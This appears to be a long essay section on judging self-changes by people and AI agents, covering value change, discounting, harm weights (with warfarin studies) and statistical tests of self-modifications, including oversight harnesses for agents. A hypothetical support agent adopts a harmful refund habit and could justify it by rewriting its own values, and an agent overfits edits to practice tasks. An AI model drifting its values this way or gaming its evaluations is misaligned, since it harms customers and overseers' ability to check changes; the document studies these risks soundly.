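Judging a change by the agent's new values could justify any change. Everitt and colleagues point out that for every policy there is a utility function that gives the highest score exactly when the agent follows that policy. The support agent could start refunding every customer and adopt a utility function that ranks this as the best action. People sometimes drift in a similar direction, as when a runner starts to care about the number on her watch for its own sake.

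An evaluator could instead score each life by the values the runner would hold while living it. Staying then scores 10 and joining scores 9, so she should stay. This seems fair to both selves, but the hedonistic agent calculates the same way. If the squad trained her to be delighted by everything, joining might score higher than staying even if she lost every race and all her friends.

Predicting regret doesn't always help either. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

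### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew came to this problem because he had long been undecided about adopting a child. As a parent, he would probably care less about time with friends and more about time with the child. He proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values, each of which scores the options, and choosing the option with the highest weighted average score.

Let *w* be the weight of the runner's new self and 1 − *w* the weight of her old self. Then

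$$\text{joining}=6(1-w)+9w=6+3w$$

$$\text{staying}=10(1-w)+2w=10-8w$$

With equal weights, joining scores 7.5 and staying scores 6. She should join if her new self's weight, *w*, is more than 4/11, or about 0.36, and stay if it is less. If each self's weight depends on how long it lasts, she should join if she will hold the new values for more than four of the next eleven years. She might also give less weight to selves that are far in the future, since they will be less closely connected to her.

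These sums only make sense if both sets of scores use the same unit. Suppose the new self's scores must be halved to match the old self's unit, which makes them 1 for staying and 4.5 for joining. With equal weights, staying now scores higher, at 5.5 to 5.25. In standard decision theory, halving all of the new self's scores doesn't change its preferences.

One repair is the zero–one rule, which sets each self's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. With only these two options, the runner's two selves then tie if they are weighted equally. But the rule treats both preferences as equally strong, even if one self barely cares which option is chosen. An evaluator could also use something that matters equally to both selves, such as a night of toothache, as the unit. Pettigrew's proposal, matching intervals, also tries to put the two utility functions on a common scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia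 of Philosophy recounts, Paul replied in 2022 that such comparisons may not be meaningful, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that the comparisons are at least difficult.

Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people. The objection is serious for an account of how to choose one's own life, but it matters less for measuring net impact, which already involves adding up benefits and harms to different people.

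The calculation also counts values that the runner may never hold. If she stays, she will never acquire the new values, so it is not obvious why the score of 2 should count against staying. Briggs (2015) proposes giving priority to a person's actual preferences, whether present or future, over those she would have had if she had chosen differently. On a simple version of this proposal, staying scores 10 throughout and joining scores between 6 and 9, so staying scores higher whatever the weights. This version requires even more of the common scale, because it compares the old self's 10 directly with the new self's 9, so the two scales must have the same zero as well as the same unit.

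### Judging by well-being

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two sets of values by asking which life is better for the runner. Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane took this approach to human enhancement in 2011. Under their welfarist definition, an enhancement is a change in someone's biology or psychology that raises her chances of leading a good life in her circumstances.

Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, contrast the view that enhancement means making a person's life go better with the view that it means making some capacity stronger. Weakening a capacity can also improve a life. A soldier might take a drug to dull his memories of war, and a woman with a violent partner might want a treatment that weakens her love for him. A counsellor may feel her clients' pain so strongly that she can't do her job. According to *Moral enhancement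 and the good life*, a drug that strengthens some function is not an enhancement if it doesn't tend to make the person's life go better.

A review published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, criticizes the definition as broad enough to include sports training and academic study. This breadth is an advantage for judging self-improvement, because the same test then applies to the runner's training and a new drug. Hirsch (2025) makes a different criticism in *Well-being and enhancement*. Savulescu and his co-authors thought the debate needed a shared definition, but theirs does not seem to have become one.

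People also disagree about what makes a life good, and some of their answers bring the old problem back. If a good life means getting what one wants, the evaluator still has to decide which self's wants to count. If it means a pleasant life, a change that makes the runner easy to please counts as a benefit, much as it does for the hedonistic agent. If it consists of things such as friendship, health and achievement, whether or not she wants them, the evaluator has a standard independent of both selves, but someone must defend the list and decide how much racing success makes up for a lost friendship.

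The definition also covers only the person who changes. In the Russian's case, the peasants gain the same land whether he is a socialist or a landowner at the time, and their gain may well be larger than anything he loses. An evaluator who counts their gain may not need to decide which of his selves is the true one. The support agent's case may be simpler. If nothing can go well or badly for the agent itself, only its effects on others count, and others' values need not change when the agent's do.

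### Endorsement from both standpoints

A stricter test accepts a change only if the agent prefers it under both its present values and its new ones. Giang's plan to spend more time with Gail probably passes. Deborah's early pregnancy and the chess agent's command fail under their present values, and Cheragh's novel fails under her later ones. The test uses only each self's ranking of the options, so it doesn't need a common scale.

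The drawback is that the agent stays as it is whenever its present and future selves disagree about a change. The runner must turn down the squad, even though giving both selves equal weight favours joining. The prejudiced man can still refuse to learn, because the rule blocks any change that is worse by his present values. In his case, the harm he does to others may be reason enough to count the education as a benefit, whatever he thinks of it now.

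A series of small changes can also each pass the test but lead to an outcome the agent would never have agreed to at the start. The runner might add one training session a week, come to like racing slightly more, and then add another. After three years she could be living much as the squad does, and each step would have seemed right to her both before and after. An evaluator can catch this by also judging the latest version of the agent by its original values. A realistic agent would refuse the first step if it could foresee the rest, because it uses its present values to score everything that follows.

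## Adding benefit and harm over time

An evaluator who has chosen a baseline and a set of values still has to combine many separate gains and losses. *Discounting the Future* treats well-being as spread across a grid of people and times, and asks how the cells of the grid add up to one value. The formula for net impact given earlier adds up the people. To add up the times as well, the evaluator needs a horizon, a discount factor and a harm weight:

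$$N_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t}\left(B_t-\lambda H_t\right)$$

*B* is the benefit and *H* is the harm in period *t*, both relative to the baseline and written as positive numbers. The harm weight λ is the number of units of benefit needed to offset one unit of harm. The discount factor γ multiplies an effect once for each period of delay, so an effect in month 3 counts for γ³ times its size. *T* is the horizon, the last period the evaluator counts.

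For the support agent, *B* is 60 every month, while *H* is 0 for the first six months and 90 from month 7 to month 24. The plain total below uses γ = 1 and λ = 1, and the last two columns each change one of these settings.

| Horizon | Benefit so far | Harm so far | Plain total | With γ = 0.95 | With λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 360 | 0 | +360 | +302 | +360 |
| 12 months | 720 | 540 | +180 | +191 | −90 |
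| 18 months | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 | +109 | −540 |
| 24 months | 1,440 | 1,620 | −180 | +49 | −990 |

The same monthly gains and losses can produce different totals. A company that wants to keep the refund habit can stop counting at month 6 and report +360, while a critic who gives harm extra weight can report −990.

All these totals assume that the evaluator can value each month separately and then add the results. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, made the same assumption about enjoyments and sacrifices at different times. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, calls it controversial but defends it on practical grounds, because evaluators usually lack the information that a more complicated rule would need. The assumption can mislead in the runner's case, because her two fast months may be worth much less to her if they were preparation for a race she then missed.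 An evaluator who knows this can enter the disappointment as a harm in the month of the race.

### Choosing the horizon

Net impact covers all the time that a change's effects last, so the right horizon for the refund habit is 24 months. Evaluators often stop earlier because they need an answer sooner or can't separate late effects from those of other events. These are good reasons to be less sure about the later months, but not to count their effects as zero. Stopping at month 12 gives a total of +180, but by then the change does 30 units more harm than good every month, so the total will fall to zero by month 18. An evaluator who has to stop early should therefore report the latest month's balance next to the total. The six-month figure would be correct only if the company undid the change at month 6 and the false complaints never began.

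Some effects have no foreseeable end. If a change brings a small gain every year forever, the undiscounted sum grows without limit and outweighs any finite harm in the present. Ramsey met this problem when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He instead summed the amounts by which each year's enjoyment falls short of the highest attainable rate, which he called Bliss, because that sum can be finite. On his illustrative figures, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he acknowledged was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

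Many economists treat the problem of infinite sums as a reason to discount. Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that any discount rate above zero, however small, makes the sum finite, as long as there is a limit to how well any one year can go. The problem therefore gives no reason to choose a rate as high as 3% or 5%.

### How much a discount factor matters

Suppose someone can give up some consumption now in exchange for one extra unit later. Greaves defines the discount factor as the size of sacrifice at which the exchange stops being worthwhile. The discount rate *r* is the speed at which this factor falls with time. If the rate is constant, the factor after *t* years is

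$$R(t)=e^{-rt}$$

Over long periods, small differences in *r* have large effects. An effect 100 years away counts more than 54 times as much when *r* is 2% a year as when it is 6%.

Over two years, the rate matters far less. At 6% a year, the support agent's 24-month total is still about −146. It becomes positive only if γ is below about 0.966 a month, which reduces an effect's value by roughly a third for each year of delay. A factor of 0.95 reduces it by 46%. Greaves notes that rates of 4 to 6% a year are fairly common for public projects lasting up to 30 years, so the company would need an unusual reason to use 0.95. People discount for several reasons, which don't all justify the same factor, or even the same factor for benefit and harm.

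### Pure time preference

Pure time preference means giving well-being less value only because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Parfit argues in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that timing has no moral importance in itself. Using the example of deaths from escaped radiation, he writes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives a figure nearer 300 million, but the conclusion is just as hard to accept.

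Greaves sets out two further arguments against pure time preference, one of which imagines that Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. An evaluator with a pure time preference may have to call the later life the worse outcome, even though it is better for Sarah and no worse for anyone else.

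The other argument is that discounting the future but not the past can lead to predictable regret. Ben enjoys every doughnut equally, but he discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day and does not discount the past at all. On Monday he chooses to have one doughnut on Tuesday rather than two on Wednesday, because the extra day's discount makes two doughnuts worth only 0.8 of one. On Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, as he could have predicted on Monday. An agent that reviews its own changes every month could regret its decisions in the same way, without having learned anything new.

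Defenders of pure time preference point out that people may care more about those close to them, and that later generations are more distant relations. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected such reasons. Parfit accepts that kinship can matter but thinks its effect should level off. Our children may have a stronger claim on us than our grandchildren, but the fifteenth generation hardly has a stronger claim than the sixteenth. He also denies that kinship matters for grave harms. If a government expects its nuclear tests to kill several people, it should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims will be foreigners.

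Another defence of discounting is that a zero rate demands too much of people alive now. Greaves cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which it would require them to save over two-thirds of their income. Parfit replies that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up, we should state that limit directly. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. Preventing the major one would demand nothing extra of us, but a discount rate could still lead us to prevent the minor one instead.

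Some economists argue that a democratic government should discount the future because its citizens do. Parfit answers that a majority's lack of concern for the future does not show that it is justified. Greaves adds that people's impatience about their own lives is presumably irrelevant to how a government should treat future generations. Ramsey may have made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss an earlier after-dinner talk in which he discounted the future, and endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal rate in the talk and a public rate in the paper.

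Experts remain divided on the rate. *We must discount, but how much?*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, reports that Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed 200 experts, whose answers resembled a 65% chance of a zero rate and a 35% chance of 3.15% a year. Zero seems better for measuring net impact, because the aim is to measure how much good and harm a change does. An evaluator can allow for special ties or limits on sacrifice later, when deciding what to do about the result. The runner may be free to discount her own later years, but the support agent's actions affect other people.

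### Effects that may not last

A later effect can also deserve less weight because it may never happen. If an effect has a probability *p* of surviving each month, its expected size in month *t* is its full size multiplied by *p* to the power *t*. This has the same form as a discount factor. In his 2007 review of climate policy for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. Greaves explains that this rate represents the yearly risk that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change.

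Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the company rewrites its agent's instructions, ending both the gain and the harm. The expected 24-month total is then about +49, the same as with γ = 0.95, but the company can check the 5% against its own records. Suppose instead that customers who know the trick would keep making false complaints at the same rate after the rewrite. Only the gain should then shrink with time, so the two columns need different factors, and the total falls to about −813.

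Parfit agrees that we should discount predictions that are more likely to be false, but he thinks it is a mistake to discount for time instead of probability. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and many are more likely to be true further in the future. An aging bridge, for example, is more likely to have collapsed in 80 years than in eight. He also thinks that discounting for time misstates why distant deaths should get less weight, which is because they are less likely, not because they matter less. An evaluator can avoid both problems by estimating the probability of each effect in each period and leaving γ at 1.

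### Opportunity cost and richer successors

Money received earlier can be invested to earn more. At a return of 5% a year, $100 now becomes about $265 in 20 years, so it is worth more than a promise of $200 at that date. Parfit accepts this argument from opportunity cost for anything that people can reinvest, but most kinds of well-being can't be reinvested. If an airport destroys a stretch of countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and they could not have invested next year's enjoyment to produce more later.

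The argument can also rest on a false assumption. Parfit imagines a policy that will cause genetic deformities, for which a fixed sum would be adequate compensation. Setting aside enough money today for a child born in 20 years costs less than doing so for one born next year. This is a reason to worry less about the later deformity only if someone will actually pay the compensation. If nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, this reason no longer applies, but an evaluator who has already built it into a discount rate may not notice.

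If the support agent's extra resolved cases free staff to improve the company's software, the evaluator should add the value of those improvements to *B* in the months when they occur. Discounting everything else instead would work poorly, because customers can't reinvest an answered complaint. Greaves also points out that a project can be better than spending the money now and still be worse than some other investment. The evaluator must choose which comparison to make, much as she chose between the counterfactual baseline and the best alternative.

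In economics, a large part of the discount rate usually comes from the expectation that people will be richer. The Ramsey equation combines this with pure time preference:

$$r=\delta+\eta g$$

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus, another economist, used about 5% and favoured a much slower start to cutting emissions. Greaves traces almost the whole disagreement to this difference in rates.

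The equation is for discounting goods, not well-being. An evaluator who measures well-being directly should leave out the term ηg, or she will count people's growing wealth twice. The term also matters little for the support agent, because its customers will not be much richer after two years.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an evaluator who can't decide between two discount rates should average the discount factors rather than the rates. Drupp's survey can illustrate this if we treat its two answers as the probabilities of two overall rates. The average factor is about 0.91 after ten years and 0.66 after a hundred, equivalent to constant annual rates of about 1.0% and 0.4%. The equivalent rate falls over longer periods because after a century the factor for the higher rate is close to zero, so most of the average comes from the zero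 rate.

Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that the opposite happens if the evaluator averages future values instead of present values. According to Greaves, economists have since widely agreed that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why.

Ramsey noticed a problem with using a discount rate that falls over time. If people in 1928 discounted the next fifty years steeply and later years gently, they would compare 2000 with 2050 at the gentle rate. People alive in 2000, applying the same rule, would make that comparison at the steep rate and might undo the plan. An agent that can rewrite itself is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a later version could reverse an earlier version's change even if nothing unexpected had happened.

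### Harm weights, with warfarin as an example

A harm weight can do two different jobs. It can convert one kind of event into another, as when a doctor counts a brain bleed as worse than a stroke caused by a clot. It can also express the moral view that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. The harm from the refund habit is already in units of resolved cases, so only the moral view could justify a weight above 1. Over 24 months without discounting, the benefit and harm balance when

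$$\lambda=\frac{1440}{1620}\approx 0.89$$

The company can call the change beneficial only if it counts each unit of harm as less than 0.9 units of benefit. With γ = 0.95, the break-even point rises to about 1.07 units.

Medicine has used harm weights in this way for years. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, combined the two effects in one formula:

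$$\text{net clinical benefit}=(S_{\text{off}}-S_{\text{on}})-1.5\,(I_{\text{on}}-I_{\text{off}})$$

*S* is the yearly rate of strokes and other blockages caused by clots, and *I* is the yearly rate of bleeds inside the skull, each measured on and off warfarin. These bleeds have a weight of 1.5 because their outcomes are worse. Among 13,559 patients in one American health system, the net benefit was 0.68% a year (95% confidence interval 0.34% to 0.87%), equivalent to preventing about seven strokes a year for every 1,000 patients. It was close to zero for patients with a low risk of stroke and 2.22% for those at highest risk. The pattern was similar with weights of 1 and 2. Doctors had not assigned the drug at random, so some of the difference may come from who received it.

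*A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* (Azoulay, Dell'Aniello and colleagues, 2012) applied the formula to 70,766 British patients. For every 100 patients a year, warfarin prevented 0.70 strokes and caused 0.07 brain bleeds. The net benefit was 0.63 when bleeds had a weight of 1, 0.59 at 1.5 and 0.56 at 2. The weight would have to be about ten to cancel the benefit, so doctors can disagree about the exact weight and still agree that warfarin does more good than harm.

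The weight made more difference for patients whose blood had become too slow to clot. For them, warfarin prevented 0.36 strokes and caused 0.56 bleeds. The total was −0.20 at a weight of 1 and −0.77 at a weight of 2, and the confidence interval excluded zero only at a weight of 2. Timing also mattered, because warfarin's net benefit became apparent only after three months of continuous use. An evaluator who stopped at two months would have missed it.

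Researchers have since used quite different weights. NEJM Clinician describes an analysis of the ACTIVE trials that based its weights on the risk of death or disability after each event. The rate of death after a stroke caused by bleeding was three times the rate after one caused by a clot. *The optimal antithrombotic strategy for post-stroke patients with atrial fibrillation* compares weights of 1.5, 2.44 and 3.08 for patients who had already had a stroke and also had narrowed arteries. Warfarin did worse than drugs such as aspirin at all three weights. This is compatible with the earlier results, which came from different patients and used no treatment as the baseline.

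Which harms are counted can matter as much as how they are weighted. *Net clinical benefit of oral anticoagulants in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* notes that earlier calculations left out bleeding elsewhere in the body, which puts many patients in hospital. *Net Benefit of Early Anticoagulation for Stroke With Atrial Fibrillation* includes major bleeds of this kind and weights each type of event separately.

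Patients' own weights vary too. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study in which Americans would accept an extra 6.3% risk of a less serious bleed to lower their risk of a disabling stroke by 1%, while Japanese patients would accept an extra 2.2%. One such bleed therefore weighed about 0.16 times as much as a disabling stroke for the Americans and 0.45 times as much for the Japanese. *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* concludes that the weights are value judgments on which patients can rationally differ.

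Any harm weight other than 1 also requires more detailed data than monthly totals provide. At a weight of 1.5, the net gain of 20 cases from the section on baselines counts as +20 if the agent gained 20 and lost none, but −30 if it gained 120 and lost 100.

### Who gains and who loses

A plain sum does not depend on who receives the benefit. Suppose a change raises one customer's well-being from 81 to 100 and lowers another's from 16 to 4. The total rises by 7, even though the second customer, who was already badly off, loses most of his well-being.

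Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, would add up a transformed version of well-being:

$$V=\sum_i f(u_i)$$

Here *u* is each person's well-being, and *f* is a function that rises more slowly as *u* grows. If *f* is the square root, *f*(*u*) goes from 9 to 10 for the first customer and from 4 to 2 for the second, so the total falls by 1. Choosing *f* is a moral judgment, and the square root is only an example.

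Priority weights differ from a harm weight, which applies to every loss, whoever bears it. They could even make the refund habit's total positive. If the extra resolved cases mostly help poor customers and the false complaints mostly cost wealthy shareholders, the evaluator might give the shareholders' loss a weight of 0.8, which makes the 24-month total +144. This would be a legitimate reason to go below the break-even weight of 0.89, but it depends on who the customers and shareholders are.

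Priority weights do not satisfy egalitarians. Greaves explains that egalitarians care about how people's levels of well-being compare, so they deny that each person's well-being can be valued separately and then added. The evaluator must also decide whether to give priority to bad periods or to bad lives. A month of exhausting training would get extra weight on the first view, but perhaps not on the second if the runner's life is going well overall.

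### Rights that gains cannot buy off

Suppose the support agent finds it can resolve more complaints by giving one customer another customer's home address. Many people would say this is unacceptable however many complaints it resolves. Greaves notes that some moral theories forbid certain acts, such as breaking a promise to pay a friend in order to give the money to an effective charity, even when those acts would lead to the best outcome. A minority of writers on discounting extend this idea to future generations, who may have rights that greater overall good does not override.

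Giving such violations a very large harm weight does not fully answer the objection, because enough small gains would still outweigh them. An evaluator can instead check a change against fixed limits before summing its benefits and harms, and reject it if it breaks one, whatever the total would be. This fits Greaves's distinction between how good an outcome is and what someone ought to do, because the sum can rank outcomes while the limits rule out some ways of reaching them.

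Limits are hard to set when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any change to the agent's instructions carries a tiny chance of exposing an address, so a limit of zero risk would block nearly everything. If the company allows a chance of one in a million, it is again trading a right against gains, though only when it sets the limit. Forbidding a short list of serious violations is easier to defend than rejecting every change that makes the agent worse at any task, since gains can make up for many small losses.

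### Goods with no common scale

The sum also requires the evaluator to express every effect in one unit. According to Greaves, even in ordinary policy this assumes a rate of exchange between luxuries and necessities, between one person's gains and another's losses, and between consumer goods and the natural environment. The runner may find it meaningless to ask how many seconds off her best time would make up for a lost friendship.

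Even where a rate of exchange exists, it can change. Greaves describes a future in which people have more material goods but a worse environment. An environmental improvement could then be worth more later than the same improvement now, so the discount rate for environmental improvements would be negative while the rate for material goods stayed positive. Surveys of what people would pay today can't measure that later value. Similarly, the runner may place little value on the health of her knees at 25 and much more at 60.

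An evaluator can report several totals. The review of left atrial appendage occlusion recommends publishing unweighted results, weighted results and a range of plausible weights, instead of one definitive number. This settles the question if, for example, a change comes out ahead on every total. If the totals disagree, the person deciding still has to weigh them against each other. For the refund habit, the company could report 1,440 extra resolved cases, harm equal to 1,620 cases and a break-even weight of 0.89, and separately count any customers whose rights the agent violated.

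## Testing a change before it is kept

The totals for the refund habit assume that the company knows each month's benefit and harm in advance. In practice, it has to estimate them from a trial before it adopts a change.

### Setting up a fair comparison

In a paired test, the evaluator runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and compares their scores task by task, so neither version benefits from an easier set. The evaluator should rerun the old version rather than reuse its recorded score, because its tools or the grading program may have changed since then.

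Some of the test tasks should be protected cases, which are tasks the agent already does well and must not do worse after a change. Agents usually propose changes after a failure, and a test that contains only similar failures would miss any damage to the rest of their work.

The evaluator should also keep some tasks hidden from the agent while it develops the change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recommend separate sets of tasks for developing changes, deciding whether to accept them, and reporting how good the final agent is. Even hidden tasks become less useful with repeated use, because each decision to accept or reject a change reveals a little about them.

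Both versions need the same computing budget. Suppose an agent resolves 70% of cases at the first attempt and can tell when it has succeeded. If it gets a second, independent attempt at the rest, it will resolve 91% without getting any better at the work. Pu and colleagues cite research in which self-modifying agents lost their advantage over simple search once both had comparable computing budgets. A change that uses more attempts may still be worth keeping, but the evaluator should count the extra computation as a harm.

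Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can handle the same task differently each time. Scoring an unchanged agent several times shows how much its score varies by chance. Repeats can't replace a larger set of tasks, though, because running ten tasks four times each gives a better estimate for those ten tasks but little information about others.

### Separating a gain from luck

Suppose the support agent resolves 70% of test cases before a change and 76% after it. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such a difference. If each version runs on its own random sample of *n* tasks, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, it is

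$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks per version, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is about one standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. With 1,000 tasks per version, the standard error falls to 2 points, so the same rise is about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 400 trials.

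Evaluators often treat a difference of less than two standard errors as possible noise. By that standard, the company needs about 850 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points. It needs roughly four times as many for a gain of 3 points.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version completes and *c* the share that only the old version completes. Then

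$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the new version resolves 6 cases out of 100 that the old version failed and loses none, the gain is about 2.5 standard errors. If it resolves 10 that the old version failed but loses 4, the gain is still 6 points but only about 1.6 standard errors. These figures are rough with so few cases. Comparing the versions on the same cases gives no extra precision if their results on each case are unrelated, but the evaluator still learns which cases the change lost.

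### Choosing among many candidates

A self-improving agent may test dozens of changes before it keeps one. Suppose it tests 20 useless changes independently, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Picking the change with the best result also overstates its benefit. If each version is tested on 100 tasks, the best-scoring of 20 changes that have no effect will appear, on average, to raise the success rate by about 12 points.

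One remedy is to set a stricter standard for accepting changes. If each of the 20 changes has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, the chance of accepting at least one by luck falls to about 5%, but genuine gains must then be tested on more tasks to pass. Pu and colleagues describe a method called SGM, which divides a fixed allowance for errors among successive changes, and another called PACE, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate when earlier results influence later tests. Both methods depend on the tests being valid.

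The evaluator can also test the winning candidate once on reserved tasks, where its earlier luck gives it no advantage. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* with an agent that edits its own weights. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter language model, did household chores in a text simulation. It wasted many steps because its reasoning reached the reply's length limit before it gave an action. In periods the paper calls nights, it studied records of its work, wrote edits to its weights and tested each edit against the previous night's version. Both versions used the same tasks and random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices.

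The software instructed the agent to treat any difference within two standard errors as noise. It also blocked the agent's access to 300 of the 3,553 practice tasks, though the agent could request a confirmation on 256 of those 300 once a night. The agent was to keep an edit only if the failure it targeted became clearly less common and the share of completed tasks did not clearly fall.

On the fourth night, the agent completed more tasks in its own tests with an edit in place, though never by more than two standard errors. It showed no gain on the reserved tasks. The agent withdrew the edit and concluded that it had probably fitted the change to the practice tasks.

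The second night's edit passed confirmation, cutting the share of steps without an action by 6.3 points (standard error 1.1) on the reserved tasks. Fan and colleagues then compared the edited and original agents on further tasks that had not been used on any night, running each task with 48 new seeds. The edited agent's share of steps without an action was 6.4 points lower, almost the same as in the confirmation, and it completed 45.2% of tasks, compared with 41.6% for the original (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.9 to 5.2 points).

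The agent kept one edit in four nights, which is little support for the paper's claim of continual self-improvement, but the experiment shows why a confirmation is useful. The confirmation's second condition was rather weak, because the standard error for completed tasks was 2.1 points, so a true fall of 3 points would usually not have been clear enough to stop an edit.

### The Self-Healing Harness

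A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built one in which the agent writes new rules for itself and a separate program determines which rules are kept. The agent can't edit that program, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules.

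After each turn, the harness scores the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. If a score stops improving while still low, or drops more than 0.15 below its best, the harness checks whether the agent chose the right tools and used them correctly. If this check also finds a failure, the harness stores the session and leaves the agent a notice. The agent can then read what happened and write a rule, such as to check a file's location before deleting it. The rule applies provisionally while the harness tests it.

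The harness replays up to three stored failures of the same kind and up to two protected cases with the new rule in force. In this system, a protected case is a stored session together with the scores that were good in it, so a session that failed in one respect can still protect the others. The harness accepts the rule if it meets two conditions:

- on at least one of the failures, the score that the rule is meant to improve rises by 0.05 or more;
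- no score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

When replay is impossible, the harness monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or happens sufficiently less often. This fallback uses no protected cases. It was the only test available for one set of command-line tasks, where the harness accepted all 70 rules the agents proposed.

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched runs, using four language models on four sets of tasks. The sets contained 168 tasks with simulated apps, 10 command-line tasks, 50 airline customer-service tasks, and 114 retail customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task four times. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness accepted 1,244. It rejected 383 because of replay results, and 211 of those (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but worsened a protected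 case. A test of only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

That percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often such rules do damage, because the harness compares each replay with the score on file instead of a fresh run of the old agent. It stored the failures because their scores were low and protected other cases because their scores were high. If the agent tried again with no new rule, its worst scores would tend to rise and its best scores to fall, so a rule that does nothing could seem to repair a failure and harm a protected case.

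Checking many scores also makes a harmless rule more likely to fail by chance. Five cases with four scores each give 20 chances for a drop. If each score had a 5% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck, independently of the others, a harmless rule would fail 64% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that small changes may be due to chance and that they did not measure how often repeated replays agree. The test can also miss harm, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, and some accepted rules may have caused damage elsewhere.

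Agents with the harness had a higher average task-completion score in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 on the retail tasks. The agreement across all 16 comparisons is better evidence than any single result, although the runs were not independent because they shared tasks.

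Even so, the results don't show that rejecting rules caused the improvement. The harness raised the total cost by 72%, and the agents without it did not get a matching budget increase. The paper also lacks a run in which the harness accepts every rule immediately, the natural comparison for judging whether testing rules first helps.

One run got worse as accepted rules accumulated. On the app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's advantage over the same model without the harness fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the model may have paid less attention to each as the list grew.

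The harness also replays all stored cases under all active rules, but this check responds only when the score on one of those cases falls by at least 0.05. It can miss a smaller decline spread over many other tasks. An evaluator is more likely to notice such a decline by regularly comparing the current agent with the original one on new tasks. Three of the five runs with data of this kind improved over time, so the decline was not inevitable.

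### Forbidding losses or weighing them against gains

The harness rejects a rule for any measured loss beyond the margin, however much the rule improves elsewhere. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, instead let gains make up for losses. They divide the total change in an agent's expected score into two parts, which in simplified notation are

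$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}=Z\,g-(1-Z)\,\ell$$

*J* is the average score over all the tasks users bring, and *Z* is the share of those tasks that the old agent fails. *g* is the average gain on the failed tasks, and *ℓ* is the average loss on the tasks the old agent gets right, which the paper calls retained tasks. A task that the old agent fails only some of the time counts partly in each group.

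Suppose the support agent went from 700 to 760 resolved cases by gaining 100 and losing 40. Then *Z* is 0.3, *g* is 100/300 and *ℓ* is 40/700. The previously failed cases add 0.10 and the previously resolved cases subtract 0.04, for a net gain of 0.06.

Cai and colleagues propose two acceptance rules based on this division. Their Two-Gate rule sets a minimum contribution from failed tasks and a maximum average change, up or down, on retained ones. It counts the whole permitted change as a loss and requires the minimum contribution to exceed that loss by enough to cover sampling error. If the company permits an average change of 0.10 on retained tasks, the possible loss is 0.07 of the overall score, so a contribution of 0.10 leaves 0.03 to cover sampling error. Measured-margin instead subtracts the loss measured for the candidate. That leaves 0.06 to cover the error, so this rule can accept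 changes that Two-Gate would reject.

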